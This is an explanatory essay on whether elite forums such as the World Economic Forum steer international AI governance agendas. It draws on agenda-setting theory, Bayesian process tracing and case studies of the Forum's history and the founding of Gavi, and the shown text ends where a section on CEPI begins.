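# Do elite multistakeholder forums steer international AI governance agendas?

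## What elite multistakeholder forums are and how their influence can be tested

Elite multistakeholder forums are standing, invitation-based bodies that bring together business, government, academia and civil society but cannot make binding rules. The best known is the World Economic Forum ("the Forum"), a Swiss foundation that holds its annual meeting in Davos each January. Executives, ministers, scientists and campaigners discuss public problems there, such as trade, disease, climate change and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Many of them can pass laws or sign treaties in their jobs at home. The question is whether such gatherings steer what governments discuss and adopt on AI.

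Elite multistakeholder forums probably steer international AI governance agendas only at the margins. A forum can introduce an idea to people with authority and money sooner than they would otherwise have met it. In global health, Davos hosted the launch of bodies that governments later funded, such as the vaccine alliance Gavi. There is much less evidence that a forum changed what governments adopted on AI. Alarming incidents and the governments that host AI summits seem to explain more of what has reached national leaders. It is hardest to judge how far forums shape officials' understanding of a problem before negotiations start, because such influence leaves few records.

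### Forums, open bodies, summits and treaty bodies

Klaus Schwab, a professor of business policy in Geneva, founded the World Economic Forum in 1971 as the European Management Forum. Its early meetings dealt with how European companies could catch up with American management practice, and politicians first came in 1974. It took its present name in 1987. About a thousand large companies fund it. According to the Forum's *In pictures* (2026), close to 3,000 people from 130 countries attended the 2026 meeting, including nearly 830 chief executives and chairs. The Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) adds that 64 heads of state and government came, part of a record turnout of senior leaders.

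That guest list makes it easy to mistake Davos for a government summit, and Garsten and Sörbom report in *Discreet Power* that people often do. They studied the Forum on and off for four years, in part by going to meetings they had been refused entry to. In their sample of participants from 2011 to 2013, 41 percent came from business, 16 percent were senior public officials, 16 percent came from non-governmental organisations and 13 percent were academics. Schwab told them that nobody had given the Forum a mandate. The president of a business association described it to them as "an idea distributor" rather than a place where decisions are made, but added that its corporate partners use it as a venue for making their own decisions.

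The Forum's leadership overlaps with that of public institutions. Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reported that the Forum's trustees voted on 4 December 2026 to offer the chair to Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank. She is due to start in the second half of March 2027, and Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche remain co-chairs until then. Lagarde had also attended in 2017, as head of the International Monetary Fund. Careers like this make influence hard to trace, because a central banker who takes up an idea after Davos may well have heard it at work first.

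The Munich Security Conference (founded in 1963) and the Paris Peace Forum (2018) are comparable, though neither fits the definition perfectly. Munich leans towards defence and foreign ministries, and the Paris forum started as an initiative of the French president. But in both, the organisers choose guests from several sectors, and agreements made there do not bind states.

The Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations body, also brings companies, officials and campaigners together to talk, but anyone can come. Governments meeting in Tunis in 2005 asked the UN Secretary-General to convene it "in an open and inclusive process". The forum's *Overview of IGF* sets out its mandate, which includes identifying emerging issues and bringing them to the attention of the relevant bodies, so agenda-setting is an explicit part of its job. A background paper from the forum explains that it has no oversight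 role, and its participants don't negotiate an outcome. The Swiss IGF's *About the IGF* describes the forum's purpose as informing and inspiring those with policy-making power.

Governments also control whether the Internet Governance Forum exists, which is not true of Davos. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent after two decades of temporary mandates. According to *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, an account by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, some states wanted a separate segment for governments, and others feared that this would undo the forum's multistakeholder character. They settled on a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part. When the World Economic Forum tried to build its own internet governance platform, the NETmundial Initiative, critics objected that it lacked this openness.

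Government-hosted summits, such as the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, are different again. Executives and researchers attended those summits, but a state sent the invitations, set the programme and asked other states to sign a declaration. These declarations are political promises, whereas the states in a treaty body negotiate a text that binds those that ratify it. Any companies and campaigners that attend treaty negotiations usually do so as observers.

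These differences affect what would count as evidence. When a host government puts a subject on a summit's programme, it has already taken that subject up, and no theory of informal influence is needed to explain this. A Davos panel can cover the same subject without any government having acted on it.

### What an agenda is

John Kingdon, the American political scientist whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* most later work builds on, defined an agenda as the subjects to which officials are paying serious attention. The review *What Enables and Constrains the Inclusion of the Social Determinants of Health* quotes him as also including the attention of "people outside of government closely associated with those officials". That is too broad for this question, because many guests at Davos fit that description, so a lively panel there would count as a change in the agenda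 by definition. Here, "agenda" means the set of problems and proposed remedies that governments are seriously considering at a given time. This definition is narrower than Kingdon's in leaving out people outside government, and wider in including proposed remedies.

A problem can pass through four stages on such an agenda, and a forum might matter at only one of them.

Agenda-setting starts with attention, when ministers and officials begin to spend time on a problem. Their time is scarce, and Cairney (2018) points out in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that policymakers have to ignore most problems and that the size of a problem is a poor guide to whether they notice it.

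Then comes framing, which defines what kind of problem something is and so which remedies seem to fit. Cairney's example is tobacco. The scientific evidence on smoking was strong, but campaigners also talked about harm to children, estimated the economic costs, and described smoking as an "epidemic", which made it a matter for public health authorities and weakened the case for leaving it to personal choice. AI is at least as open to framing. People who see it mainly as a source of growth will want investment and skills, while those who see it as a hazard will want testing and limits. The choice of frame also affects whom politicians listen to. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes research by Schiff which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced what legislators in the US Congress took up when the discussion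 was about economics, but not when it was about ethics.

The next stage is the choice of venue, the body in which governments discuss or decide an issue. Advocates who find little support in one body often try another, a tactic that political scientists call venue shopping. The way an issue is framed tends to match its venue. For example, the AI measures that CADE describes in the UN document that made the Internet Governance Forum permanent concern capacity-building, such as a fellowship for government officials. Those measures fit a process about digital development, where limits on dangerous models would be unexpected.

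Adoption is the last stage, when governments agree on a text, pay for something or set up an institution. Many problems that get serious attention never reach it. Signé reports a refinement by Herweg and colleagues, who separate an "agenda window", in which a problem is matched with a proposal, from a later "decision window", in which somebody has to assemble the votes. In a further revision by Øvald, the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and a different set of people bargain afterwards. A forum full of chief executives may be well placed to influence the agenda window but have little use in the decision window, where party discipline and vetoes matter.

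### Catastrophic AI risk and where governments discuss AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes very large-scale harm, through misuse or through loss of human control. Misuse would include a group using a model to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct or stop them. The concern is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Biased hiring software, lost jobs and copyright disputes can be serious problems, but they fall outside this definition. They compete with catastrophic risk for ministers' time, so a forum could greatly increase attention to AI in general and still leave attention to catastrophic risk unchanged, or reduce it.

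No single body makes international AI rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. The G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance in 2025. The European Union's AI Act is regional law, but it also applies to foreign companies that sell into the European market. There are also AI summits, a network of government institutes that test models, and technical standards bodies. The claim that Davos steers "the" AI agenda is therefore too vague to test unless we specify which of these bodies would have acted differently without Davos, and how.

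### Why ideas wait

An idea can circulate at conferences for years before any government takes it up, so someone who looks only at the last year will tend to credit whoever promoted it most recently. Kingdon explains this delay by dividing policymaking into three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible incident that moves a problem up the agenda. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group pressure and changes in the public mood. An issue can advance when the three streams come together in a short "policy window". Policy entrepreneurs work to bring them together, investing years of time, money and effort in a proposal.

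The streams move at very different speeds. Attention shifts from issue to issue within weeks, while workable solutions, in Cairney's summary, take years or decades to develop. Specialists propose an idea, others object and amend it, and the people who would have to accept it slowly get used to it, a process Kingdon called "softening up." By the time a policy window opens, it is too late to start drafting, so solutions are usually developed first and attached to problems later.

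Elite forums meet every year whether or not a policy window is open, which suits the slow work of softening up. A forum might deserve some credit for an idea that governments adopted a decade later, but how much is hard to tell, because the idea will also have passed through universities, ministries, think tanks and company policy departments. A focusing event doesn't settle that question either. Signé cites Birkland's finding that such events do not open windows automatically. Whether they do depends on how clear the cause and the harm are, and on whether organised groups are ready to use the moment.

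Kingdon studied the US federal government, which has one president and one Congress, so his account may not carry over to international politics, though researchers have applied it there with reasonable results. *Global health in the European Union* uses it to explain why global health rose on the European Commission's agenda, culminating in a high-level event in 2010, and then apparently lost momentum. A more serious complaint is that people use the model loosely. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reports that 3,459 articles cited this body of work from 2014 to 2022, but only 334 set out to apply it. It also repeats an earlier review's criticism that researchers share the vocabulary without sharing the definitions. The model is safest as an explanation of timing, and it can't establish who caused what in a given case. It does give researchers a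 reason to look far back for the origin of an idea and to distrust the last visible step before adoption.

### Three tests of steering

A forum steers an agenda if it makes the agenda different from what it would otherwise have been. It might add an item, change how an item is framed, move it to another venue or bring it forward. It might also help keep an item off the agenda, which is much harder to detect because no document records it. Three tests follow from this definition.

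To pass the priority test, a forum must have acted before the government did. If a ministry had already published a proposal, a panel discussion the following January can't have been its source. The test rules out a surprising number of claims, but passing it proves little, since the forum may have heard early about an idea that was already about to spread.

The tracing test requires that a distinctive phrase, a definition, a draft or an institutional design appear first in the forum's work and then in a text adopted by a body with authority or money. Unusual elements are better evidence than common ones, so finding calls for "responsible AI" in both places is not evidence of influence. Copied wording with the same odd list of exceptions would be strong evidence, as would minutes in which an official says the draft came from the forum.

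The difference test is whether the decision would have come out differently without the forum. It is the hardest test, and the definition of steering depends on it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the forum, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether the same people had other ways to reach the same ministers and what happened to similar proposals that had no forum behind them. Occasionally, events provide some evidence. The Forum cancelled its 2021 annual meeting because of the pandemic and held online sessions instead, and that November the member states of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, still adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. This is only weak evidence that intergovernmental work on AI can proceed without Davos, because the drafting had begun well before and the Forum's year-round programmes continued.

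A launch at Davos passes none of these tests by itself. Founders who announce a new partnership there have normally already found the money, the partners and the name, so the launch comes after the decisions that matter and doesn't show where the design came from. They could usually have announced it elsewhere, such as in New York in September, when national leaders gather at the UN. Garsten and Sörbom repeat an example from the Forum's own list of milestones, in which F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela made their first joint appearance outside South Africa at the 1992 annual meeting. But formal talks on ending white-minority rule had opened in South Africa in December 1991, so the meeting in Switzerland displayed a process already under way.

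Launches can still be relevant. A launch may be the public result of work that began in a forum's meetings, or the deadline of a January announcement may have pushed hesitant donors to commit. Both claims are about what happened before the launch, so they need evidence from that period.

### Weighing the evidence

Most real evidence falls between proof and nothing, so it helps to have a rule for how far a given fact should move anyone's opinion. Researchers who do process tracing, which means explaining a single case by checking rival explanations against detailed evidence, increasingly take that rule from probability theory. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, set it out in the form of odds. Applied to steering, it reads:

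posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | steering) / P(evidence | no steering)

The prior odds are how likely steering seemed, compared with no steering, before the new evidence. P(evidence | steering) is the probability of finding that evidence if the forum did steer the decision, and P(evidence | no steering) is the probability of finding it if the forum did not. The vertical bar means "given". The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours steering. The posterior odds are how likely steering should seem, compared with no steering, after the evidence is taken into account. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however vivid the evidence is.

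Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that the Forum steered a decision start at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent. We then learn that the founders launched the project at Davos. The chance of that might be 60 percent if the Forum had steered the decision and 50 percent if it had not, since founders with a finished project would want to present it to presidents either way. The ratio of the two chances is 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.4 and the probability to about 29 percent. Now suppose that an archive yields a Forum working paper containing a peculiar clause that later appeared in the adopted text and nowhere earlier. Such a find is unlikely even if the Forum did steer, perhaps 30 percent, but without steering the chance might be 3 percent. That ratio is 10, which raises the odds to 4 and the probability to 80 percent. The estimates for the second find have to take the first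 as already known. Otherwise the calculation could treat two facts from the same source as independent.

Fairfield and Charman argue that "no steering" is too vague to put a probability on, so the alternative has to be a concrete explanation. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. For AI there are at least three alternatives: a government had its own reasons to act, an incident forced the issue, or a company or campaign group lobbied ministers directly and also happened to speak at Davos. The lobbying explanation needs particular care. Signé describes work by Khanal and colleagues, who call the big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote problems,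 supply the solutions and mobilise political support all at once. Firms with that much reach hardly need a forum, so even if an idea of theirs appears first at Davos and then in a ministry, it may have reached the ministry another way.

The starting odds are also open to dispute. Fairfield and Charman suggest stating them and giving reasons, treating every explanation as equally likely at first, or reporting only the likelihood ratios so that readers can apply their own priors. Repeating the calculation with different starting odds shows how much they affect the result. In the example above, even odds would have led to 92 percent instead of 80, and most of the change from either starting point comes from the archive find. If the launch were the only evidence, a reader who started out sceptical would still be sceptical.

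They also object to sorting evidence into tests that a hypothesis either passes or fails, because support comes in degrees. That is a fair criticism of the three tests above, which work better as a list of what to look for. Steering comes in degrees too. A forum may have been the main cause of a decision, one of several causes, or not a cause at all, and each of these hypotheses needs its own estimate. The percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously, since Fairfield and Charman warn that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness. Assigning them is mainly useful for showing where two people disagree.

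The influence of elite forums is especially hard to test because they are discreet by design. Many of their meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Internet Governance Forum, by contrast, must publish its proceedings. A missing paper trail is therefore weaker evidence against steering at Davos than at the Internet Governance Forum, because at Davos we would expect roughly the same lack of records whether or not steering occurred. Asking participants doesn't always help. An academic who had spent five years in the World Economic Forum's expert councils told Garsten and Sörbom that he never knew what, if anything, the councils were achieving.

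## How a forum without legal authority can affect policy

The World Economic Forum has no vote in any body that makes international rules. Switzerland recognises it as an "other international body", but according to the Austrian Parliament's *Das Weltwirtschaftsforum* (2026), this status brings privileges only in Switzerland and does not make the Forum an international organisation. It can affect policy only if people with legal authority or money act on what they hear from it.

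### Who pays for the Forum and who leads it

Companies provide most of the World Economic Forum's money. In the year to June 2025 the Forum took in 468.5 million Swiss francs, of which 286.7 million, or 61 percent, came from partnerships and memberships, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Fees for taking part in meetings added 39.6 million, and restricted funds, which donors give for a particular purpose or period, added 61.1 million. The Forum had 925 partner companies that year and a record 973 the year after, according to its September 2026 announcement.

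Fortune (2026), drawing on past disclosures and academic work, reported that the Forum's annual fees start at around $75,000 and rise to $758,000 for "strategic partners". Each Davos delegate also needs a badge, which reportedly cost up to $35,000 in 2025. In return, the Forum promises influence over its own work. The World Economic Forum's *Strategic Partner Associate*, which describes one tier of member companies, lists "privileged access" to the Forum's networks and a part in shaping industry, regional and global agendas.

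The typical member company has annual sales of more than $5 billion, so the top fee is at most about 0.015 percent of its sales. A few good meetings with customers could justify that expense. The fees are therefore weak evidence that companies are buying influence over governments, though they do show that the Forum has to keep these companies happy.

The World Economic Forum's leadership has changed several times since 2025. Klaus Schwab gave up the chair in April 2025, and an internal investigation into allegations about his management found no serious wrongdoing. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé, took over as interim chair and resigned in August. Three days later the trustees elected Larry Fink and André Hoffmann as co-chairs. Børge Brende, the president and chief executive, resigned in February 2026 after scrutiny of his contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Alois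 Zwinggi, previously a managing director, now runs the organisation. Xinhua reported that Christine Lagarde, the incoming chair, will leave the European Central Bank on 7 February 2027, nearly nine months early. Hoffmann wants a stronger board of trustees now that the founder has gone, according to Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026).

This turmoil gives some evidence that the Forum doesn't rely mainly on Schwab to attract partners and guests. In October 2025 Swissinfo described the Forum as "battered internally and diminished externally". Yet the number of partners kept rising, and three months later a record 400 senior political leaders came to Davos, by the Forum's own count in The Hans India's *WEF 2026 focuses on most challenging issues in world* (2026). People seem to come because the other guests do, and a change of chair doesn't alter that much.

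### From the guest list to a government decision

The Forum's work starts with selecting people. Garsten and Sörbom found that staff may spend a year checking a possible guest's education, career, expertise and integrity. The manager in charge told them that her motto was "right person at the right time, in the right agenda". Another member of staff said that the Forum had even turned away the president of Mexico, who had wanted to join a meeting on his own initiative. An internal team also vets companies before they become partners or members.

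If this goes well, the Forum gains convening power, the ability to get people who hold authority or money to attend and talk to one another. But it controls only the invitations. According to the Austrian Parliament, Germany's Olaf Scholz was the only G7 leader to travel to Davos in 2025, and the leaders of Brazil, China and India, who had given keynote speeches in earlier years, stayed away. Most G7 leaders came the following year. Because attendance by heads of government varies this much from year to year, the Forum can't count on having the right ones there when an issue is ready for a decision.

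The Forum gets its topics from several sources. During Garsten and Sörbom's fieldwork, about 1,500 experts met each November in small councils to work towards the January programme. Partner companies also propose subjects, and a donor who gives restricted funds can keep a project going that the Forum might otherwise drop. The weakness at this stage is that the Forum covers too many topics. It has 11 centres, on everything from cybersecurity to urban transformation, and it livestreamed more than 220 sessions from Davos in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Stakeholder Metrics*. Almost any subject of public concern will appear somewhere on the programme, so its inclusion is very weak evidence that ministers paid attention to it.

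The private meetings are harder to dismiss as a source of influence. The World Economic Forum says that at Davos in 2025, heads of European intelligence agencies discussed threats with companies, diplomats held talks on Myanmar and the Western Balkans, and more than 80 business leaders met President Zelenskyy to discuss rebuilding Ukraine. Political leaders and heads of international organisations also have their own closed gathering. These meetings can save months of arranging visits, and they let people try out ideas before having to defend them in public.

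Guests attend as individuals, however, and don't speak for their governments or companies. This helps them talk freely, but it also means that a minister's agreement doesn't commit the ministry to anything. The minister's officials may not even know what the minister said.

One group that the Forum prepared at its 2025 Davos meeting did gain an official connection. The group brings chief executives and policymakers together to work on European competitiveness, and it started that June in coordination with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. But this is poor evidence that the Forum put competitiveness on the Commission's agenda, because Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had delivered a report on the subject to the Commission in September 2024, four months before Davos. The Forum may have given executives a more regular way to press their views on an existing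 priority.

The World Economic Forum's publications, of which the *Global Risks Report* is the best known, reach people who aren't invited to its meetings. They turn surveys and expert discussions into rankings, estimates and principles that officials can quote. For example, in a recent project on the fragmentation of the financial system, the Forum estimated that unchecked fragmentation could cost up to $5.7 trillion. In less than a year it then produced two sets of principles, one of them a guide for policymakers on using economic pressure without destabilising markets. The Forum says more than 25 chief executives and chairs "validated" these principles. Business leaders therefore approved rules of conduct for governments, but the Forum's description of the project doesn't mention any government adopting them. Such texts bind nobody, including the companies that pay for them, since the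 Forum attaches a disclaimer that its findings don't necessarily represent the views of its members or partners.

Initiatives go further because they have members, staff and a budget. Some don't need governments. In the First Movers Coalition, more than 100 companies use their purchasing power to create demand for cleaner products, so the coalition can change what suppliers make without legislation. Others involve a government from the start, such as a programme to raise economic growth that the Forum launched with Egypt in 2025. The Forum's AI alliances are also initiatives of this kind. Members join voluntarily and can lose interest, and donor-funded projects may stop when the grant ends.

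None of this changes public policy until uptake, when a body with authority or money adopts the idea, the wording or the institution. The Forum has unusually direct access to such bodies. In mid-2025 its trustees included the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO), the president of Singapore, and Rwanda's minister for information technology, alongside the chairs and chief executives of large companies. But the head of the WTO cannot change a trade rule without its member states, and a minister needs the agreement of the finance ministry, the lawyers and often a parliament, where most members have never been to Davos and some dislike it. An idea can skip several of the earlier stages, since a single conversation might be enough to get it to the right official, but it still needs uptake, the stage over which the Forum has the least control.

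### Discretionary governance

The fullest study of how the Forum tries to overcome this weakness is *Discreet Power* (2018), by the anthropologist Christina Garsten and the sociologist Adrienne Sörbom. They went to Davos three years in a row, followed the Forum to Istanbul and Dubai, and interviewed Schwab, staff at the Geneva headquarters, funders and guests. Where guards kept them out, they talked to whoever was nearby, including drivers, bartenders and protesters.

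Garsten and Sörbom describe the World Economic Forum's influence as "discretionary governance", in two senses. The Forum works discreetly, out of public view, and at its own discretion: it and its members decide who takes part and what to discuss, without the controls that voters and parliaments have over a government. Garsten and Sörbom argue that the Forum relies on what they call seduction, or getting people to want what it wants. They borrow this idea from the political scientist Joseph Nye, whose "soft power" is the ability to shape other people's preferences by attraction.

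Much of the Forum's influence comes from the status it gives its guests. An invitation marks someone as important, but it covers only one event. The Forum decides each time whether to invite them again, so guests have a reason to stay useful. The academic who doubted that his council achieved anything still hoped for an invitation to Davos, and he thought most of his colleagues came back each year for the same reason. The researchers also gained status by association when they had lunch with a well-connected guest in a Davos café. The waiters kept the table for them for days afterwards, apparently believing that they were important.

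Their central finding is that the Forum's authority is fragile. Because it has no mandate, its authority lasts only as long as others regard it as legitimate, and it has to keep earning that recognition. It must also persuade others to take its ideas into their own organisations.

This is good evidence about why people attend and cooperate, but much weaker evidence about what governments did afterwards. The researchers spent a lot of their time outside the most important meetings, and an ethnography of meetings isn't designed to follow a proposal through a ministry. Still, the ethnography suggests a way the Forum could affect policy. An official who wants another invitation has a reason to promote the Forum's themes at home and to avoid subjects that would embarrass the hosts or the other guests.

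### Why exclusiveness also limits the Forum

Fifteen years earlier, the political scientist Jean-Christophe Graz had reached a more sceptical conclusion in *How Powerful Are Transnational Elite Clubs?* (2003), arguing that the Forum's influence depends on a "social myth", a shared belief that has real effects because people act on it, whether or not it is accurate. If executives and ministers believe that the people at Davos run the world economy, they will make sure to attend, and their presence then seems to confirm the belief. A foundation official whom Garsten and Sörbom met at Davos said, "If you are not here, you do not exist."

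Graz thought the same exclusiveness limits a club's influence. A closed club can bring powerful people together, but lasting political change also needs the consent of many people outside it, which the club has no way of winning. Excluding people also gives them a reason to organise. In January 2001 campaigners opened the World Social Forum in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in opposition to the Davos meeting held at the same time.

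If Graz is right, critics who exaggerate the Forum's power help sustain it. The conspiracy theories that the Austrian Parliament mentions, which present real meetings as a plot to run the world, would have the same effect.

Garsten and Sörbom treat exclusiveness mainly as a source of power, while Graz emphasises its drawbacks, but they may be describing different stages of policymaking. Exclusiveness may help the Forum get a minister's attention, then make it harder to win over the legislators, unions and smaller states whose agreement may be needed to adopt a policy. If so, the Forum should do best where a few donors or companies can act by themselves, and worst where it tries to change institutions in which every state has a say, as it has done at least twice.

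### The Global Redesign Initiative

The Forum began the Global Redesign Initiative in 2009, when the financial crisis had made international institutions look inadequate. Several governments supported it, including Qatar, Singapore and Switzerland, and the Forum's expert councils supplied many of the proposals. The initiative produced a report of about 600 pages, *Everybody's Business* (2010).

Its main proposal was that coalitions of willing governments, companies and civil society groups should start work on a global problem without waiting for everyone else. Under the usual procedure, governments negotiate until enough of them agree on a text, and then each decides whether to accept it. The Forum wanted to keep intergovernmental bodies at the core of the system but stop assuming that they were always the most important part. Formal institutions could support the coalitions or build on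 their results.

There is a serious case for working through such forums, because negotiations among nearly 200 states are slow and one determined government can often block them. Companies also have money and technical knowledge that many governments lack. The business association president who spoke to Garsten and Sörbom believed that "nobody is in charge of global problems" and that only business had the resources to deal with the serious ones.

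The best-known critic is Harris Gleckman, a former UN official who wrote a reader's guide to the report and later a book, *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018). He objects that a coalition of the willing has no fair rule for deciding who belongs to it. Even a poor country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the conveners of a multistakeholder group decide which companies, campaigners and governments count as stakeholders, and those left out cannot appeal. It is also unclear who is responsible if the group's solution does harm. The Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation in Amsterdam that has published some of Gleckman's work, sees the redesign as part of a wider corporate capture of global governance, in which public institutions come to serve companies' interests at the public's expense.

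No intergovernmental body adopted the redesign. States did not amend the UN Charter to include companies, and only states vote in the General Assembly. Critics reply that the plan is taking effect piece by piece. They can point to the Sustainable Development Goals, agreed by governments in 2015, which explicitly encourage multistakeholder partnerships.

The dates are evidence against crediting the Forum with that. At the UN's Johannesburg summit in 2002, eight years before the report, governments were already promoting voluntary partnerships with companies. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, had gone to Davos in 1999 to propose what became the Global Compact, a set of voluntary principles for business. In that case, the UN brought the idea to the Forum and used its audience to promote it. The redesign report may have made such partnerships more respectable, or given their supporters better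 arguments, but the movement for them was already well under way.

### The 2019 partnership with the United Nations

The Forum's second, more modest attempt was the Strategic Partnership Framework it signed with the UN on 13 June 2019 to speed up work on the Sustainable Development Goals. The framework covers finance, climate change, health, digital cooperation, gender equality, and education and skills. It provides for regular contact between the leaders of the two organizations, and for invitations to the Secretary-General and other senior UN officials to speak at or attend the Forum's meetings.

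Hundreds of civil society organisations signed an open letter asking the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to end the agreement. They argued that it gave large companies preferential access to the UN at the expense of states and public-interest groups, and that it would damage the UN's legitimacy. Gleckman added that member states had not had a proper chance to review the agreement. The Forum's accounts give the complaint some support, because they show that the Forum gets most of its income from companies and so can hardly claim to represent all sections of society equally.

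Defenders can reply that the framework was not legally binding. It gave the Forum no vote, no seat in a UN negotiation and no power over the UN budget. Any state could ignore whatever came out of it, and UN officials had already been going to Davos for decades.

That is a good answer to the claim that the UN handed over authority, but it doesn't settle whether the Forum could affect the UN's agenda. Agenda-setting works through access, familiarity and early conversations, none of which requires a binding agreement. The critics document access much better than its effects. To show capture, they would need to find UN decisions that served companies and that the UN would probably not have made without the partnership.

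The 2019 framework can't have started the UN's work on digital cooperation, the part of the framework closest to AI. Guterres had appointed a panel on the subject in July 2018, and it published its recommendations on 10 June 2019, three days before the framework was signed. The UN's later work on digital policy drew on that panel and led to the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which governments first agreed to create the UN's AI panel and dialogue. Influence through the Forum's network is harder to rule out, since Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, co-chaired Guterres's panel and has also sat on the Forum's board.

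## Global health: vaccine partnerships launched at Davos

Vaccines are the strongest case for the Forum's influence. Gavi buys childhood vaccines for poor countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds the development of vaccines against epidemics. Both launched publicly at Davos, Gavi in January 2000 and CEPI in January 2017, and governments have since given both large sums. Neither needed a treaty, so a few donors, UN agencies and companies could start them on their own. Early minutes and plans from both organisations show how much their founders had settled before the Davos launches.

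### How Gavi came about

By the late 1990s the spread of childhood vaccination had stalled. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then head of the World Health Organization (WHO), told Gavi's first board meeting that coverage with the six traditional vaccines had stood at about 80 percent worldwide since 1990, and at just over 50 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Newer vaccines were hardly reaching poor countries. Children in the United States routinely received eleven vaccines, compared with six in Malawi. Her speech is in the meeting's minutes (GAVI 1999).

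The Children's Vaccine Initiative, an alliance of UN agencies, foundations and drug companies, had already been working since 1990 to secure vaccine supplies, develop new vaccines and improve delivery. *The World of Immunization* attributes its closure in 1999 to the growing urgency of getting existing vaccines into poor countries.

Nobody can claim sole credit for the idea of replacing it. In March 1998 James Wolfensohn, president of the World Bank, invited the heads of international agencies, drug companies, academics and campaigners to a meeting in Washington. According to *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance*, the participants were wary of creating another international health agency and agreed on a partnership instead. Bill Gates then held a dinner for the working group that came out of the meeting, along with possible funders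 and campaigners. Brundtland later said that Gavi might not have been created without Wolfensohn's initiative.

A conference of 34 participants in Bellagio, Italy, set up a provisional board in March 1999. The Rockefeller Foundation says it immediately made $500,000 available, which allowed a secretariat to start work. The board met in Seattle that July and decided the alliance's mission, functions and structure.

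Gavi had most of what it needed to operate by 28 October 1999, when its full board first met in New York. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation had committed $750 million over five years to a vaccine fund. The board agreed that the fund would first buy vaccines against hepatitis B, yellow fever and Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia. Countries could apply if they had a national income of no more than $1,000 a head and a population below 150 million. The first round of applications would run from March to June 2000. The board also approved a plan to launch the alliance at Davos.

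### What the Forum added to Gavi

The board met again in Davos on 31 January 2000, a few hours before the launch. The Gates Foundation had already contributed $175 million. The Forum's organisers provided a panel session, advance publicity and an audience of executives and politicians. Brundtland, Gates and Wolfensohn spoke, as did the president of Mozambique, the head of UNICEF and the chief executive of the drug company Merck. GAVI records (2000) list press coverage in Britain, the United States, Canada, Germany, Japan, India, Ethiopia and South Africa.

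Carol Bellamy, the head of UNICEF, told the audience that one reason for coming to Davos was that the alliance would need more money than the Gates Foundation and President Clinton had promised. Clinton had said he would ask Congress for $50 million. The speakers also adapted their case to the audience. In October Brundtland had presented immunisation as a way to reduce poverty, and at Davos she added that poverty was bad for business.

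The World Economic Forum has since claimed a larger role. Its *Vaccine Alliance celebrates 20 years, saving 13 million lives* describes Gavi's mission as based on "the innovative Forum concept of multistakeholder collaboration". Klaus Schwab had been promoting cooperation between business and other groups since the 1970s, so the concept could have influenced Gavi. But the Children's Vaccine Initiative is a much closer model, and many of the same organisations took part in it. The working group that followed Wolfensohn's meeting produced the detailed rules for the vaccine fund. Gavi's *How an audacious idea led to a healthier generation* places the Davos launch after "many months of hard work and lengthy negotiations", when the alliance was ready to go public.

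We can use the likelihood-ratio rule to estimate how far the early agreement on money should lower our belief that the Forum was necessary. The rule compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations. In the first, Gavi would not have started at anything like its actual size without the Forum. In the second, the World Bank, the UN agencies and the Gates Foundation would have started it anyway and announced it somewhere else. The evidence is that three months before Davos, the foundation had already committed $750 million and the board had adopted rules for spending it.

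All the numbers here are illustrative. If the Forum was necessary, such an early commitment would be surprising, because a donor who needed Davos to bring the partners together would probably have waited. Put the chance at 15 percent. If the Forum was unnecessary, an early commitment is roughly what we would expect, so put that chance at 75 percent. Starting from even odds, the calculation is:

posterior odds = 1 × 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2

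Odds of 0.2 mean a probability of about 17 percent, down from 50. Someone who started at 25 percent would end at about 6 percent.

The 15 percent is the figure most open to dispute. Founders usually line up money before a launch, so the early commitment may be weak evidence about whether the Forum had helped them behind the scenes. Raising the 15 percent to 50 for that reason would lower the probability only to 40 percent. I would stay closer to 15 percent, because if the Forum had helped, there should be some sign of it in the preparations, but the World Bank, Gates and the Rockefeller Foundation hosted the main gatherings of 1998 and early 1999.

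The calculation applies only to Gavi's founding. Governments later became its main funders, and the attention it got at Davos may have helped persuade some of them to contribute. The early Gates money is almost no evidence for or against this second claim, so the likelihood ratio for it is close to 1.

### Ebola and the making of CEPI

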